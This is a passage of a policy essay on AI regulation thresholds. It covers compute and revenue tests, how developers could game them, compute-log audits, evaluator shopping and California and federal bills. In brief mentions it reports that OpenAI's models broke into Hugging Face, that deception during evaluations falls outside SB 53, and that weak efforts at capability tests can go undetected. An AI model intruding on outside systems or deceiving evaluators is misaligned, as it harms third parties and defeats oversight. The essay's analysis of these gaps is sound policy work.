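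The rule that is harder to game also covers companies that pose no special danger. The next table applies the thresholds in Anthropic's framework (10^25 FLOP, $500 million of AI revenue and $1 billion of research spending) to four invented companies.

| Company | Compute | AI revenue | Research spending | Above all three? | Above compute and one financial line? | Above any one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
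| Laboratory funded by investors | 10^27 | None | $3 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large seller that recounts its compute | 9.9 × 10^24 | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | $200 million | No | No | Yes |
| Software firm using other companies' models | None | $800 million | $100 million | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic has moved between these designs. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which it published in 2025, suggested covering developers with revenue of about $100 million or research or capital spending of about $1 billion. The 2026 framework makes compute a necessary condition as well. This exempts the software firm, but it also lets the large seller avoid coverage by staying below the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act would exclude the investor-funded laboratory from its upper two tiers, because a company with no revenue can't meet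 the $50 million test however much it spends.

An "any of" rule is less of a burden if crossing a single threshold triggers only a light duty. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that a compute threshold should work as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Crossing any one threshold could require a company to file a short declaration, which the regulator would use to decide whether the heavier duties apply. The software firm would spend an afternoon on the declaration, and the large seller would have to explain its compute.

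### Covering the company, and reaching below the line

Rules aimed at single models give developers a reason to keep each model small. Anthropic's framework instead covers a whole company once it has one model above 10^25 FLOP and meets the financial test. The company must then publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. A company that trains a large teacher model in-house and sells only the student would have to assess both if the teacher is substantially riskier. The framework doesn't cover a company whose models all stay below the compute threshold, and it adds paperwork for small models that raise no concern.

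Developers can also use accounting to game company-wide tests. The FRONTIER Act prevents some of this by counting affiliates and looking back over three years. Delaying a few contracts into the next year would therefore help a developer less than under California's law, which uses a single calendar year.

The regulator needs the power to designate companies that stay below every threshold, as the European Commission can. The FRONTIER Act's summary mentions no such power. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model is above 10^26 operations. Keeping a model under that threshold would also exempt it from these emergency orders, which gives developers more reason to game the threshold.

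Under designation, a developer can't know in advance whether it will have to comply, companies will lobby the agency over individual cases, and a government could use the power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic wants safeguards against this kind of overreach in any power to block models. Its options include limiting the agency to a list of specific violations, requiring equal treatment of equally capable models, and giving developers a fast appeal to the courts. Limiting designation to listed violations would protect honest companies, but it would also allow any method of avoidance that the drafters hadn't thought of.

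### Moving the line

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow. JD Supra cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, many of them presumably far from the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods let equally capable models stay below the threshold.

Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year and expects that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but its summary doesn't mention lowering them. Raising them would address Sacks's worry about smaller firms, but Congress would have to lower them if cheaper training let capable models fall below them.

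Frequent threshold changes are hard on developers, who plan training runs months ahead. A notice period helps them, but it also gives them time to rush to finish a large run before a stricter threshold takes effect. Each review is also another chance to lobby.

### The case for one plain number

All these refinements give up some of the advantages of a simple compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that training compute is objective, that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold exempts academics and small companies. The founder of a small company can read "10^26 operations" and quickly know that the law doesn't apply. If the rule adds three indicators, a designation power and a yearly review, the founder needs a lawyer to work that out, which is a greater burden for a small company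 than for a large competitor that already has lawyers.

The burdens of a complex rule are also certain, while the gaming it would prevent is mostly hypothetical. This is a good reason to start with a simple rule, but a weaker reason to leave that rule unchecked. Sparing small firms paperwork means collecting little information from them, so any gaming would have gone unnoticed.

### Compute accounts and audits

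An itemised account is the least burdensome check. For each model, the developer would list the operations used for pretraining, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, experiments and any teacher model, and explain how it calculated each figure. The regulator could then apply its own rule about what counts, and would see a large teacher model even if the law excluded it from the total. The account exposes exclusions that suit the developer but not false entries, and it contains details that would be useful to competitors.

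To catch false entries, auditors need the underlying logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how that could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person or account responsible, and usually the model and data involved.
2. It sorts the jobs into categories such as serving customers, research that improves capabilities, and other research, and estimates how much of its hardware sat idle.
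3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of a random sample of the projects it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development. They worry especially about computing power that the logs don't cover and about capabilities research labeled as something else, which can happen without any intent to deceive. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

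The proposal is meant to check how a company divides its computing power, and 6% may be good enough for that. It is less adequate for enforcing a threshold on a single model. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, a company that uses a billion H100 chip-hours a year could hide 60 million of them. At 40% utilisation, that is about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for eight training runs at the European threshold. A company with 20 million chip-hours could hide only about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Log audits would therefore work best on smaller developers, who have the most reason to stop just under a threshold but can least afford an auditor.

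Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in a company's SB 53 safety framework first, and later in a document that carries heavier liability, such as its financial filings. They expect that executives who could be punished for a false report would start checking their staff's numbers.

### Reporting standards and outside testers

Compute audits can't detect a weak effort at a capability test. A reporting standard would require a developer to state which model version it tested and when, how many attempts and which tools it allowed, and how uncertain the result is. Under the broader standard in Anthropic's framework, readers of the public report should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as they would with all the company's information.

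Anthropic's own risk report two months later arguably met that standard, because METR agreed that the overall risk was low. Yet the public version left out the company's doubt about its threshold for faster AI research. A useful standard would have to cover each threshold separately, at least when the result is close.

The framework's rule for system cards, which describe a new model's tests and behaviour, has a similar weakness. A developer must publish one if its new model is materially more capable in a risk area than its earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards. The developer makes that comparison itself, so a low test score could also exempt it from publishing the test.

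Company proposals tend to be vaguest about measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for regulation because it specifies in far more detail how federal law should override state law than how to measure models, define thresholds or set up assessors.

Outside testers choose their own tests and don't depend on the developer's effort, which makes it much harder for the developer to underperform deliberately. The main danger is that a company will hire whichever tester demands the least. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Paying evaluators from a common fund would also keep them from going easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again. The FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors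 and have Congress's audit office report on their independence every year, but each very large developer would still hire its own.

Good testers are scarce, and they need access to dangerous models and trade secrets, so each extra tester adds a risk of leaks. Companies also dislike the cost. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about aggressive auditing in the Great American AI Act, the broader federal framework that the FRONTIER Act came from. IAPP's *A view from DC* says that framework called for audits of large developers twice a year. The FRONTIER Act requires one a year, with continuing assessment only for the very largest.

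### Staff and penalties

An employee may know things that no log records, such as why a training run stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal channels for concerns, forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith, and ban contracts that stop them from going to the authorities. These protections would add very little burden. They work best against lies and hidden memos. They work poorly when a developer counts in a generous but lawful way, because a worried employee would have no violation to report.

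Penalties have the same limit, but their size matters for outright falsehoods. The FRONTIER Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation per day. If a false compute count were treated as one continuing violation for a year, the maximum penalty would be $365 million, and a 5.5% chance of paying it would cancel the $20 million saving in the earlier example. But a flat daily amount is much harsher for a small company than for a large one, so Anthropic would scale penalties with worldwide revenue and increase them for repeat offences.

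### Would a secret line work?

People cannot aim just below a threshold if they do not know where it is. Banks use this idea against money laundering by setting confidential limits, above which a transaction triggers an alert. These limits are in addition to a public one: since 1970, US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as smurfing, and in 1986 Congress made the splitting itself a crime.

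Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for bunching below two such limits at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They applied the tax studies' curve-fitting method to roughly 300,000 transactions from 2019 and found no excess of transactions below either limit and no gap above. When the bank dropped one of the limits, the pattern of transactions didn't noticeably change.

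That is consistent with secrecy working but doesn't prove it. Perhaps few criminals used those kinds of transaction, or the careful ones stayed far below any limit they could imagine. The test may also be less sensitive than the simulations suggest. It reliably detected simulated smurfing that affected 0.5% of transactions, but for one type of real transaction, the curve was off in the opposite direction by more than twice the effect of that smurfing, so a small amount could have gone undetected. A single leak is also enough to undermine a secret limit, and Jensen and colleagues mention several cases of bank employees helping launderers.

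A published law can't easily keep its threshold secret, as banks do with their alert limits. A bank counts the money itself, and its customers don't have to do anything when they reach the limit. AI developers count their own compute and have to notify the regulator when they cross the threshold, so they need to know what it is. Punishing them for failing to report that they had crossed a secret threshold would be unfair, and they couldn't budget for the duties that crossing it brings. There are also only a few dozen large developers, so they could probably work out the number by comparing which of them had heard from the regulator.

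Secrecy works better for compliance checks than for the threshold itself. A regulator can publish the threshold but keep secret its test questions, inspection dates and reasons for picking a particular developer. Another option, based on the 1986 law, is to ban arranging a training run to avoid a threshold. Prosecutors would have to prove that motive, though, and a company that trains a sparse model could credibly give another reason for doing so.

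### What California and Congress are considering

California may move away from size thresholds for its most basic duties. On November 18, 2026, the Governor released recommendations that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Developers couldn't avoid those standards by staying small, but small developers would face costs that they don't have under SB 53. The heavier duties would presumably still need a threshold.

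The review also calls for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would make it much harder to test a weak early version and improve it afterwards. Other recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are only recommendations so far, but Governor Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Auditors would have risked more than losing a client under a version of the auditing legislation described by the California State Assembly, which would also have let the state suspend or remove them.

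California's review also recommends broader incident reporting, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without triggering SB 53's reporting requirement. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would both keep SB 53's loophole, which excludes deception during evaluations.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but if developers found a gap in the federal thresholds, no state could close it. In its June framework, Anthropic accepts federal override only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes.

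In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would reportedly let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Safety advocates strongly criticized the draft, and Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

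No federal threshold is close to becoming law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since July 23, when it was introduced and referred to two committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
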